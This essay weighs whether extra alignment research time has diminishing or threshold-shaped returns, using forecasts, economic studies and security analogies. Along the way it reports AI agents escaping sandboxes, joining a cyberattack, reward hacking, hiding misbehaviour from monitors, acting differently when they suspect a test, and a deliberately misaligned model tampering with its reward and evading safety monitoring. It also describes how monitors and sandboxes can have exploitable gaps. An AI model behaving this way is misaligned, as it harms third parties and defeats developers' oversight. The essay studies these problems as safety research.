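# Diminishing and threshold-shaped returns to extra alignment research time

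## What an extra month of alignment research is meant to buy

Alignment research is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals that their developers intend. It draws on the neighbouring fields of interpretability, which studies what happens inside a model, and testing, which looks for dangerous behaviour before a model can do harm. Alignment researchers worry most about an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Nobody yet knows with confidence how to prevent this in systems much more capable than people, and some of those who build AI want development to slow down so that the research can catch up. According to *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown. People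 who agree about the danger still disagree about how much safety each extra month would add.

### Months between milestones

Time is scarce near human-level AI because AI models can do AI research. Each generation helps build the next, so progress may speed up just when the systems become dangerous. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which forecasts this process, defines two milestones. The first is an Automated Coder, an AI that can replace the entire coding staff of an AI project. The second is top-expert-dominating AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Between the two, AI also takes over what the group calls research taste, the judgement about which experiments to run and what to learn from them. After that, human researchers no longer determine how fast research progresses.

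In one worked example, the AI Futures Project assumes the whole transition would take a year and a half at full speed, though it is highly uncertain about that number. If the number is roughly right, researchers would have about eighteen months to study a succession of new systems, each soon to be replaced.

The value of an extra month of alignment research depends a good deal on which models exist at the time. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, thinks that for a long time models were too limited for this work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because the models of the day could neither act coherently in the world nor deceive anyone very well. He likens studying alignment on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, and considers current models far more useful for research.

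A slowdown is a period in which the capabilities of the most advanced ("frontier") AI systems advance more slowly than they could, and a pause is the case in which they do not advance at all. Either gives researchers more months between one capability level and the next, but the number gained can differ a lot from the stated length of the measure. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), the forecaster Eli Lifland considers a rule that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build its successors. He expects it to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and top-expert-dominating AI by three and a half to five. He estimates that postponing one large training run by six weeks while all other research continues would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he suspects that this is slightly too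 low. These are medians of very wide distributions, and the waiting-period figures generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement.

The value of an extra month also depends on how capable AIs are when it comes. If a government limited capability research to a small, constant share of each company's computing power, most of the extra time would come while AIs were still relatively weak. The AI Futures Project would rather have it later, when going too fast is riskier and AIs can help with the research.

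When a rival is close behind, the lead limits how many extra months can go to alignment research. The lead is the number of months a leading developer or country can lose before the rival catches up. The same group puts the raw American lead over China at four to eight months. It thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, since much Chinese progress depends on American algorithms and on training models with the outputs of American ones. For a single company, *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of rough notes on what a responsible leading company should do, assumes a wider range of one to twelve months.

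An international agreement could loosen that limit, because the rival would slow down too. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario the group recommends rather than predicts, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. A company might manage a three-month delay alone, but a ten-year delay needs a treaty that countries keep.

Baseline risk is the probability of catastrophe with no slowdown, which is 75 percent in the worked example above. The marginal value of a month is how much one more month of research lowers the probability of catastrophe, given the months already spent. This matters to anyone deciding when to stop, because a month's value can be far from the average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a year's slowdown would cut the risk from 50 percent to 40, an average of a little under one percentage point a month. The first month might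 remove two points and the twelfth less than a quarter of one. Or the first ten months might remove one point in total and the eleventh month eight.

An extra month can also do harm. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan distinguishes the danger of having a model of a given capability in the world from the danger of moving to a stronger one whose properties nobody knows. Gan points out that slowing down leaves the second danger unchanged and prolongs exposure to the first. An extra month therefore has value only if its research reduces risk by more than the added exposure increases it.

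### A text and a bridge

Returns to alignment research diminish if each further month lowers risk by less than the month before. Proofreading a long text follows this pattern. The first pass finds most of the errors, and each later pass takes as long but finds fewer, because the remaining errors are harder to notice. One reason to expect diminishing returns in alignment research is that developers would start with quick fixes, which are known, cheap safety measures that they could apply within weeks or a few months.

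Returns are threshold-shaped if months of research lower risk little until a technique or a body of knowledge reaches a certain quality, and then lower it a great deal. A bridge works in a similar way. It carries no traffic when it reaches nine tenths of the way across a river, and the last span makes it usable even though that span takes no more steel than the one before it.

Both analogies are incomplete. A proofreader might discover on the fourth pass that a whole chapter rests on a mistake, so later passes don't always yield less. Once the bridge is open, further work on it has diminishing returns, since a second lane helps less than the first. Alignment research is varied enough that it could easily include both kinds of work at once, with quick fixes helping in the first weeks while a slower project is not yet far enough along to be useful.

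### Knowledge, technique and risk

Much of the confusion about returns comes from the word itself, which can refer to three different things.

The return on an extra month of alignment research can be a better understanding of why models behave as they do, or a better technique, such as a test that catches models with hidden goals more often. It can also be a lower probability of catastrophe, which is the purpose of a slowdown. A government deciding whether to give up part of its lead needs to know how much that probability would fall, but researchers who report good progress are usually talking about understanding or technique.

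Steady progress in alignment research can produce a sudden drop in risk. Consider an interpretability-based audit, which searches a model for hidden goals or deception by examining its internal workings as well as its behaviour. Suppose understanding grows steadily and the audit improves with it, catching three in ten misaligned models, then five, then eight. When it catches only three, a clean result is weak evidence that a model is aligned, and a company with a valuable product waiting will not rely much on the audit, whatever the result. At some higher detection rate, the company or its regulator starts letting the audit decide whether a model goes into use. Risk drops at that point because someone is acting on the results, even though the research advanced at a steady pace.

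The jump therefore depends partly on how institutions respond to alarms. A company that took every alarm seriously would get some protection even from the poor audit, and its curve would look more like the proofreader's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that keeping a model under control depends on how well developers can look inside it and whether they are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. More research time improves the first but does not directly affect the second.

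A company can lower risk without adding to knowledge by finally applying a precaution everyone already knew about. A brilliant result adds to knowledge but doesn't change the risk if no developer uses it.

Formal treatments tend to merge the three. Gan treats safety knowledge as a stock that research adds to, measured so that each added unit halves the remaining danger at a given capability and pace. This is reasonable for working out what regulators can promise, but it fixes the shape of the returns in advance, because a steady gain in knowledge can never produce a sudden gain in safety. His central unknown is how productive the research is. If it is very productive, a short delay adds a lot of safety, but if it is weak, the same gain may take years. He notes that no one has measured that productivity in units of danger, and the shape of the curve is no better known.

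Researchers can count papers and score their techniques on test cases, but they have no fast way to check whether the probability of catastrophe has gone down. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team at the AI Futures Project wrote the scenarios, says in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that this is because a capable model with the wrong goals might realise it has them and hide them until hiding them no longer matters.

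### What hangs on the shape

First, the shape of the returns affects whether a short slowdown is worthwhile. A slowdown uses up some of the lead over competitors and postpones the good that more capable systems would do. Amodei, who argues for slowing, mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If returns diminish, a company or country can slow down, gain the most from the first few months, and stop when another month no longer seems worthwhile. If returns have a threshold that takes longer to reach than the lead allows, a short slowdown sacrifices nearly as much per month and achieves almost nothing.

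A developer with a lead must also choose whether to use it early or save it. *Some thoughts on automating alignment research* considers a simple case in which a cautious coalition keeps its lead until further progress would pose a significant risk of AI takeover, then stops advancing and puts all its effort into alignment. *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* similarly recommends that, by default, the company save its pause until AI is capable enough, in principle, to take over safety research, because a month of pausing then yields more work. It allows exceptions, such as when security is so poor that rivals advance mainly on stolen models and algorithms. Slowing early then loses little of the lead, since the rivals slow down as well.

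That argument involves both how many months of slowdown have already been used and how capable AI has become, which are easy to confuse. The first month of a pause can be worth a lot because AI is already very capable by then, but that isn't evidence against diminishing returns to additional months.

The shape of the returns still affects how to divide the months. If returns diminish, a developer with six months might do well to spend two at each of three capability levels, and so get the easy early gains three times. But if a technique needs five months of work at a single level before anyone can rely on it, the same schedule fails at all three levels. How badly it fails depends on how much of the work carries forward to the next, stronger model. Gan assumes that knowledge can keep protecting later models, and finds that his results depend heavily on this.

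A slowdown may also end earlier than intended. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay on the ten-year scenario, treats collapse of the deal as the biggest risk of going too slowly, and notes that the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. If returns diminish, a slowdown that ends early has already delivered most of its value, but if there is a threshold still to reach, it may have delivered hardly any. In that case the world could even be worse off than with no slowdown, because computing power keeps accumulating in the meantime. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that a race resumed after a failed agreement might use ten or even a hundred times as much computing power, and would therefore go faster. His team proposes that both sides agree beforehand to destroy the new data centres if the deal breaks down.

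Some people think a few extra months are worth fighting for, and Amodei believes "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. Others think only years would help. Lifland says making the risk very small would take "many years of slowdown", and Kokotajlo is not sure even a decade would be enough.

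## The case that the first months are worth most

A team with a list of possible safety measures and limited time will usually start with the measures that take little time and help a lot. This ordering alone makes returns diminish, even if research never gets harder.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer has three projects. Repairing faulty training tasks takes one month and lowers the risk of catastrophe by three percentage points. Building a monitoring system takes two months and lowers the risk by two points. Studying how models acquire their goals takes six months and lowers it by three. If the team works in that order, the first month lowers the risk by three points, the next two by an average of one point each, and the last six by an average of half a point each. If the team works in the opposite order, the most valuable month comes last.

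The team can only get the largest gains first if it knows roughly which projects will help most and the projects don't depend on each other. For example, if most of the gain came from a monitoring system that only worked once the team understood how goals form, that gain would come late whatever order the team preferred.

Events in 2026 suggest that developers working at full speed leave many quick fixes undone, so a slowdown could help even with fixes that take only a week. A developer might well make some of these fixes anyway, in which case the first extra month would go to the next item on the list.

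Much of a frontier model's training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. Developers call each task, with its tools and scoring, an environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by the spring the company was producing environments faster than its systems could check them, and flaws were appearing faster than staff could fix them. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI admits that its monitoring had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which models used tools. According to Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (2026), hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a sealed testing environment in July and took part in a cyberattack on another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026)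 adds that, judging by later tests, the safeguards already protecting its public products would have prevented the attack. If OpenAI's own assessment is right, it only had to apply safeguards it already had.

### Harder ideas and crowded fields

Research may also get harder as it goes on, because people find the easy ideas first. The best-known evidence is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb examined how much research it takes to sustain a constant rate of progress. One of their cases is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. They estimated the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers. By the 2010s, keeping up the doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers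 as in the early 1970s. Research productivity, the rate of progress per researcher, therefore fell by almost 7 percent a year. For the American economy as a whole, they estimated that research productivity halves about every 13 years.

The apparent pace of chip progress also depends heavily on the unit of measurement. Research effort grew eighteenfold over four decades, doubling roughly every ten years, so each doubling of effort went with about five doublings of the number of transistors. Progress sped up enormously when measured in transistors added, but slowed down when measured in doublings per researcher.

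For safety, the probability of catastrophe is what matters, and it can't fall below zero. If research kept halving a 40 percent risk at a steady rate, the first halving would remove 20 percentage points, the second 10, and the third 5. The gains must therefore shrink eventually, though not necessarily from the first month.

If research productivity falls by 7 percent a year, the rate Bloom and his colleagues measured in chip engineering, the twelfth month of a slowdown is only slightly less productive than the first. Alignment research would have to use up its good ideas far faster than that to explain why the first three months should achieve more than the following nine.

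Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, observed in *The Law of Logarithmic Returns* (2014) that returns to research often look logarithmic. This means that each doubling of the total effort produces a similar gain, so going from one year of work to two is worth about as much as going from ten to twenty. Returns may follow this pattern because nobody knows beforehand how hard a problem is.

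If returns are logarithmic, how quickly they diminish over the months of a slowdown depends on how much relevant work people have already done. Assuming a constant rate of work, if ten years of earlier work count towards the problem, the twelfth extra month is worth only about 8 percent less than the first. If just one month counts, because the model is new and older results don't apply to it, the first extra month doubles the total work, and the twelfth is worth less than an eighth as much as the first. The argument for the first months is therefore strongest for work that starts afresh with each new model, such as checking its training environments or testing how it behaves when a task goes wrong, and much weaker for general questions that researchers have been studying for years.

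Crowding is another reason extra effort may yield less. People who work on a problem at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, which economists call stepping on toes. If doubling a team raises its output by only two thirds, a hundred people working for two months will achieve more than two hundred working for one. Crowding therefore makes calendar time more valuable relative to staff, but it gives no reason for the second month to be worth less than the first.

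A slowdown at a company would probably begin with a surge of people, which gets a lot done in the first weeks, though less per person. Monthly output then falls when people return to their old jobs. In a security drive that began in April 2026, for example, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and most teams had met the conditions for returning by early summer. Companies probably duplicated each other's work too. In August 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI were building automatic systems to catch agents trying to break out of their training environments. Each company needed a system that fitted its own machines, but their engineers must have solved many of the same problems. Automated alignment researchers might duplicate each other's work even more if they are all copies of one AI.

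Ordering seems the most important of the three arguments over a period of months. The argument's strength depends on what the easy measures are and how much danger remains after a developer has applied them.

### Fixes that take weeks

Repairing environments that reward cheating is probably the most valuable quick fix. If a task has a flaw, a model can earn the reward without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes an OpenAI agent that was supposed to recreate a program but instead exploited a vulnerability to reach the original, copied the answer and received the reward. In some of OpenAI's training, agents increasingly learned to probe their surroundings when their tools were missing or broken.

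Checking for such flaws can uncover many of them. In April 2026 Anthropic stopped all changes to its environments for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent of those in use for problems that included reward hacking, broken tasks and faulty configuration. It put them back into use only after repairing them. A developer can also undo some of the damage. When Anthropic noticed signs of reward hacking in one of its models in February, it discarded three days of training, returned to an earlier version of the model and changed the environments before continuing.

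These repairs stop training from teaching a model that cheating earns reward. They don't fix flaws that nobody notices, or even some that a monitor flags, since Anthropic found that human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some automatic warnings as false alarms. They also don't address causes of misalignment unrelated to cheating.

Another quick fix is to withhold the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, from graders. Developers search this reasoning for signs of trouble, but if whatever assigns the rewards also has access to it, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks good. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI showed in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025) that a model penalised for thinking about cheating learned to cheat without mentioning it. Anthropic already tried to keep rewards and reasoning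 apart, but found that a fraction of its runs had accidentally trained on the chain of thought. It traced the leak to several faulty settings and added safeguards.

Withholding the chain of thought removes one reason for a model to disguise its reasoning, but the reasoning can still mislead. During a security exercise that was mistakenly connected to the internet, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. When Anthropic later assessed this and three similar incidents, it tested new monitors that look for sabotage and recklessness in the chain of thought. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the exercise as a simulation that could do no real harm.

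Testing for a failure is easy once someone has described it. Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed misbehaviour this severe. It has since added several tests that imitate the incidents, including a security exercise with a faulty set-up and no permitted solution. In a replica of the Mythos 5 scenario, that model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Automation should make such tests even easier. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes Petri, an open-source tool in which AI agents create test situations for other models. A developer with a good collection of tests can catch a model that repeats an old mistake but may still miss mistakes that nobody has thought of, and Anthropic thinks other gaps probably remain.

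Some fixes take very little work. Anthropic now asks outside testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as telling a model not to use the internet rather than telling it that it has no access. It also asks them to check beforehand that each task has a solution, because agents facing an impossible task often look for a way round it. The same blog reports an experiment with a similarly simple change in wording, in which a model trained on examples of cheating did not learn to cheat when the training prompts asked for the cheating. Clear instructions prevent misunderstandings, but they do little to stop a model that understands the limits and ignores them. Changing the training prompts is easiest when developers already know which examples involve cheating.

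Monitoring and isolation take more time and resources. In the system that OpenAI introduced after the July attack, small detectors continuously inspect a model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to more powerful AI investigators. If the investigators find that the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages staff, who must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that the system needs roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. The system limits the harm a misbehaving model can do but doesn't make the model less inclined to misbehave.

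### Anti-scheming training

The companies describe most of these fixes in a few sentences, with little measurement. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, published much better evidence on anti-scheming training in September 2025. Scheming here means secretly pursuing goals that the developers did not intend. The study, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* by Bronson Schoen, Evgenia Nitishinskaya, Mikita Balesni and colleagues, used "covert actions" as a stand-in for scheming, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test.

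The researchers wrote a short set of principles requiring a model not to deceive people or act covertly, and to openly report conflicts between its instructions. They gave the model these principles along with various tasks and collected answers in which it reasoned about how the principles applied. They then trained the model on those answers with the principles removed from the prompt, so it would learn to recall and apply them unaided. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, with a grader that had access to the principles and rewarded the model for following them.

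A model might have memorised how to behave in the training tasks, so the researchers tested it on very different ones, using 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent in OpenAI's o3 model and from 8.7 percent to 0.3 percent in the smaller o4-mini. In a separate experiment, they applied the training to a model they had already given a hidden goal. The model largely stopped pursuing the goal, although further probing still brought out some misbehaviour.

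These results fit diminishing returns well. A single technique removed about 97 percent of o3's measured covert actions, so later work can lower the rate on the same tests by at most 0.4 percentage points.

However, the models may have recognised that they were being tested, a possibility that often appeared in their chains of thought. When the researchers varied the models' awareness of being tested, covert actions became rarer with more awareness and more common with less. The researchers could not rule out that this awareness caused part of the improvement. A model that behaves well because it thinks it is being tested may behave differently in real use.

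There is also no reason to assume that cutting the rate of covert actions to 0.4 percent, about a thirtieth of what it was, reduced the danger by the same proportion. A model that schemed skilfully would be good at avoiding covert actions that a test could reveal. The study did not try to show that the training works on a model already deceiving its developers about its alignment.

### The pauses of 2026

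OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted parts of their work in 2026, and the interruptions give some idea of what a few weeks can achieve. Anthropic used the first, a month-long freeze in April, to rebuild the system that runs its training environments, and every repaired environment had to pass a new review before reuse. Flawed environments still got through afterwards. Anthropic suspects that its work on quality prevented worse incidents, and that gaps in that work contributed to the ones that happened.

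OpenAI began its first pause in late July, after discovering what its agents had done to Hugging Face. For two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and it held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Most of the changes it describes concern security. It isolated risky work more strictly from the internet, removed shared services that an agent might exploit, and extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. It also applied its alignment training at more stages, for example by making the models that assign rewards better at detecting unsafe behaviour.

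OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a test based on the July attack. The test gave models very hard security tasks and a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra in none. Not all of this improvement came from the pause. OpenAI attributes Astra's better alignment to several long-running projects, some of which change how a model learns before reinforcement learning begins.

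In August Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. The company told Axios (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026) that it wanted time to add real-time monitoring and harden its sandboxes, the closed environments in which models run. Most of the training had resumed by the end of the month, though some environments were still waiting for human review. Anthropic has since disclosed one more break-in from its own evaluations, but it happened in January, before either of the company's interruptions.

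OpenAI's security improvements failed within weeks. On 20 September an agent working on an information-search task without permission to use the internet found that it could reach a DNS resolver, a service that translates web addresses into numeric ones, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. Kahn notes that this was the first unauthorised internet use OpenAI had reported since announcing the improvements on 18 August. The company then paused training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

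This second pause lasted 11 days, until 1 October. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes offline environments and a large search for weaknesses in which OpenAI's strongest models attacked its defences. In the statement carried by The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI says these agents found previously unknown software flaws and faulty settings that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. It repaired them before resuming. It also says it found no route to the internet that agents could trivially use while hiding their activity from its monitors.

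The AI safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had since fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they had not verified the fixes.

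This evidence can support the case for the first months, since each company found and repaired many flaws within a few weeks. But OpenAI's September search still found several ways out, which would be surprising if most of the benefit had come in its first two weeks. OpenAI may have found them because it searched harder the second time, using large teams of agents as attackers, in which case the returns to each kind of search could still be diminishing. Settling this would require a count of the serious flaws found in each week of equally intensive searching, which neither company has published.

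None of the pauses had a control group, so nobody knows how many incidents would have occurred without them. The companies paused just after serious failures, when staff would have been more careful anyway. The models also changed from month to month, as did the effort put into looking for incidents, which affects how many are found. Anthropic, for instance, first searched about 141,000 transcripts of its models' work and later widened the search to about 481 million.

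Another limitation is that the pauses dealt largely with security and containment. A better sandbox makes it less likely that a badly behaved agent reaches the internet. This is useful while people can still build sandboxes that contain such agents, but we can learn very little from it about how quickly research into models' goals reaches diminishing returns.

The pauses are decent evidence that known problems pile up while a company works at full speed, and that a few weeks can clear many of them. New problems then accumulate as the company adds environments and builds more capable models. If that pattern continues, it favours spreading a slowdown across several models.

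### Hidden misalignment

The main objection is that quick fixes may remove visible failures but leave hidden misalignment. If a model fails a test and developers train it until it passes, it may have acquired better goals, or it may have learned when to behave well. If models hide bad goals in the way Kokotajlo fears, visible failures might account for only a small part of the risk of catastrophe, and a very productive first month would barely reduce that risk. Good test results could even increase it by encouraging a developer to move faster.

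Anthropic's experience gives this objection some force. In February, it partly undid a model's training after a reward meant to encourage honesty had taught the model to pile on disclaimers. Quick diagnoses can also be wrong. On 30 July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures because the models had repeatedly written that they thought they were in a simulation. After a longer investigation, it decided that it had relied too heavily on these statements. When researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. It also admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answers.

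Even the improvement in the newer models is hard to interpret. In the replicas, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the situation was simulated. Anthropic is cautious about how far their lower rate of harmful actions would carry over to the real world.

People who think the first months are worth most can reply that many failures so far have been visible and fixable. In Anthropic's four incidents, the models kept to their assigned tasks, and the company found no sign that they tried to hide the evidence. Its new live monitors reliably catch this kind of behaviour in tests. The tendency to explain away inconvenient evidence has generally decreased from one production model to the next, and more alignment training reduced it further on a test not used in the training.

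On its own, this reply is weaker than it seems, because the failures people have seen are necessarily the visible ones. A better argument is that some quick fixes remove a cause of misalignment rather than a symptom. Anthropic tested this by deliberately training a model on 80 of its real environments in which models had cheated or could have, then putting it in simulations based on the summer's incidents. The model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked other simulated systems. In further tests, it tampered with its own reward, gave advice on making biological weapons to satisfy a grader, and repeatedly tried to evade safety monitoring. The original model and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less in the same security simulations.

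Learning to cheat on ordinary tasks therefore made the model dangerous in situations that looked quite different. A developer that repairs those tasks may also prevent some kinds of misbehaviour that it never thought to test for, and perhaps some that it would not have noticed. This is the best evidence that a month of easy repairs could reduce hidden misalignment as well as embarrassing incidents, but it comes from a concentrated dose of faulty training, in simulations that another AI was running.

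Anthropic does not think cheating in training is the only cause of misalignment, and nobody knows how much of the danger comes from it. The first months of a slowdown could be very valuable if cheating causes most of the danger. But if the worst misalignment has other causes, a developer could fix all its training environments and still be unable to tell whether its model was safe.

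## The case that some research pays only once it is mature

Some researchers think a developer can't rely on a half-finished science of alignment to determine whether its model is safe to use, so most of the benefit of a slowdown would come late.

Kokotajlo holds a view of this kind. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), Luisa Rodriguez asks him why companies can't learn from each incident and fix the cause within a month or two. His first reason is that models may hide their goals, which would leave developers without fast, reliable feedback.

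He also expects the work to come in large pieces. He foresees several changes of method on the way to superintelligence, each with many training runs, and thinks developers will probably have to halt more than once and perhaps restart some runs with a different model design. A restarted run is of little use until it is complete. If retraining took a hypothetical five months, a company with a four-month slowdown would have only the old, faulty model and an unfinished replacement.

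Safety may also slow a developer's progress for as long as it wants the protection. Kokotajlo imagines a design that replaces the written chain of thought with numbers nobody can read, and is perhaps five times as efficient. A developer that keeps the written chain of thought has to forgo that gain.

None of this shows that the early months are worth little. Kokotajlo says that "most things take more than three months," but a long project can produce benefits steadily. One use he mentions for extra time, cleaning up faulty training environments, can be done quickly. Returns have a threshold only if the benefit doesn't arrive until the work is nearly complete.

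### Steps that must follow one another

Each step of research may need the result of the last. In 2022 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies alignment, made this point against researchers who defended work that speeds up AI by saying it helps alignment even more. He was worried about losing serial research time, the calendar time that such dependent steps take and that extra researchers cannot replace.

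In Soares's simplified example, aligning an AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Researchers can split 900 of these into five-year pieces and work on them in parallel, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 are in four lines of work that each take 25 years, however many people join. If the AI is 26 years away, the researchers can finish in time. If someone brings it two years closer, they fail, even if that person completes all 900 divisible person-years in exchange. The field would then have no solution despite having done 996 of the 1,000 person-years.

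Soares thinks many people can observe models' behaviour in parallel, but that finding the right concepts for thinking about minds is much harder to divide among them. In his view, the history of mathematics and physics shows that fields often form around slightly wrong concepts. Progress then has to wait for younger researchers who have learned the old ideas but can still replace them. If a field needed to replace its concepts three times in this way, he doubts it could do so in five years, no matter how large it became.

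Research steps that depend on each other have to be done in order, which is why money and staff can't replace time. This doesn't create a threshold by itself, since each result might lower the risk a little. Soares's example has a threshold because he also assumes that an incomplete solution protects nobody. That assumption is plausible for a theory that has to cover AI much more capable than people, but less so for the human-level systems that would come first, because engineers often make things work tolerably well before anyone fully understands them.

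### Defences with a gap

A safeguard can also be nearly useless until other safeguards work too. Suppose a model stays under control only if five safeguards all work, and each has an independent 50 percent chance of working. The chance of success is then about 3 percent. Perfecting one safeguard raises it to about 6 percent, while perfecting the last, once the other four are perfect, raises it from 50 percent to 100. Each perfected safeguard doubles the chance of success, so the fifth adds sixteen times as much to it as the first.

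If any one of the five safeguards is enough, returns diminish instead. The first gives a 50 percent chance of success and the second raises it to 75 percent, but the fifth adds only about three percentage points. A developer therefore needs to know whether all its safeguards must work or just one.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, warns that layers of safeguards can all fail together. His *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (MIRI, 2017) is a fictional conversation between a computer security expert, Coral, and a philanthropist, Amber. Coral describes an amateur who invents twenty codes and applies them one after another, thinking that they can't all be breakable. An intern at an intelligence agency breaks them all in an afternoon. In another example, a programmer encrypts a password file and hides seven keys in different places on a disk. An attacker who obtains the first two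 keys has probably found a way to read the disk directly, so the other five add very little protection. Coral still approves of backup defences, but wants at least one main defence that should hold on its own.

An intelligent adversary makes gaps more dangerous because it looks for them. Coral considers a program that accepts one-kilobyte messages. Suppose that 10^100 of the roughly 10^2400 possible messages make the program misbehave. A computer sending a billion random messages a second would never find one, but someone who understands the program might. A model trying to get round its safeguards could also use its understanding of them to find gaps, so passing a huge number of ordinary tests is weak evidence that the safeguards will hold.

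Finding most of the gaps may not be enough either. The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argues in *Why Information Security is Hard* that even an attacker with modest resources can break any large, complex system, because different testers find different bugs. He thinks a program the size of Windows 2000, with 35 million lines of code, could easily have a million bugs. Even if only one in a hundred affected security, the attacker would need only about a hundred helpers.

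The threshold is steeper when the attacking model is more capable. Suppose a model finds ten flaws at random, any of which would let it in. The defender is safe only if it has already repaired all ten. If it has repaired half of all the flaws in the system, its chance of being safe is about one in a thousand. With 90 percent repaired, the chance is 35 percent, and with 99 percent it is 90 percent. Against a weaker model that finds only one flaw, the chance of being safe equals the share of flaws repaired, so each repair adds the same protection and there is no threshold.

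OpenAI's experience in September 2026 fits the pattern, since weeks of work on isolation did not stop an agent from reaching the internet through one overlooked service. But a gap in one defence doesn't always lead to disaster. Gaynor's *The worst truism in information security* lists measures that are very valuable even though they remove no vulnerabilities. For example, sandboxes can force an attacker to combine several flaws, and detecting an intrusion limits how long it lasts. These measures work best when people can notice a failure and recover from it, so they offer much less protection against an irreversible loss of control.

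Yudkowsky also thinks developers can't add this kind of robustness at the end. In a second conversation, MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), Amber suggests adding a password to an insecure operating system, which would take a couple of days. Coral objects that every part an attacker can affect, directly or indirectly, has to be robust. She expects a secure version of a novel system to take at least two years or 50% longer than an insecure one, whichever is less. If alignment is similar, quick fixes to a finished model may achieve little, and the developer may have to build a different one.

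### Odds of a million to one

In the second conversation, Amber has invested in a company that makes drones for buying and selling goods, and its leader isn't very interested in security. She hopes good advice could raise the chance of a secure product from zero to 10 percent. Coral replies that effort multiplies the odds of success instead of adding percentage points. If the odds against success are a million to one, advice that makes success five times as likely changes them to 200,000 to one, so the chance of success is still practically zero.

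The same fivefold improvement in the odds would raise a 15 percent chance of success to 47 percent, and a 90 percent chance to 98 percent. A graph of the chance of success against effort is therefore an S-shaped (logistic) curve, which is steepest where success and failure are equally likely. Effort has increasing returns below that point and diminishing returns above it.

The curve has a marked threshold only if the starting chance of success is very low. In the AI Futures Project's worked example, the baseline risk is 75 percent, which leaves a 25 percent chance of success. If each further block of research doubles the odds of success, the chance rises to 40, 57, 73 and 84 percent, and each of the first three blocks adds almost the same amount. If the chance starts at 1 percent instead, the first three blocks together add between six and seven percentage points, while the sixth alone adds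 about 15.

When the danger is small, Gan's assumption that each unit of knowledge halves it is very close to Yudkowsky's assumption that each unit doubles the odds of success. If the chance of catastrophe is 2 percent, either assumption cuts it to about 1 percent. But if the chance is 99 percent, halving the danger cuts it to about 50 percent, while doubling the odds of success cuts it only to 98 percent. The expected value of the first months therefore depends heavily on how likely catastrophe is at the start.

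Yudkowsky's odds come from a fictional conversation about drones, and he offers no measurements to support the curve. He still seems right about the general point that when success depends on many things and most of them are missing, improving one can easily make no visible difference. He gives much less reason to think that alignment is in that position.

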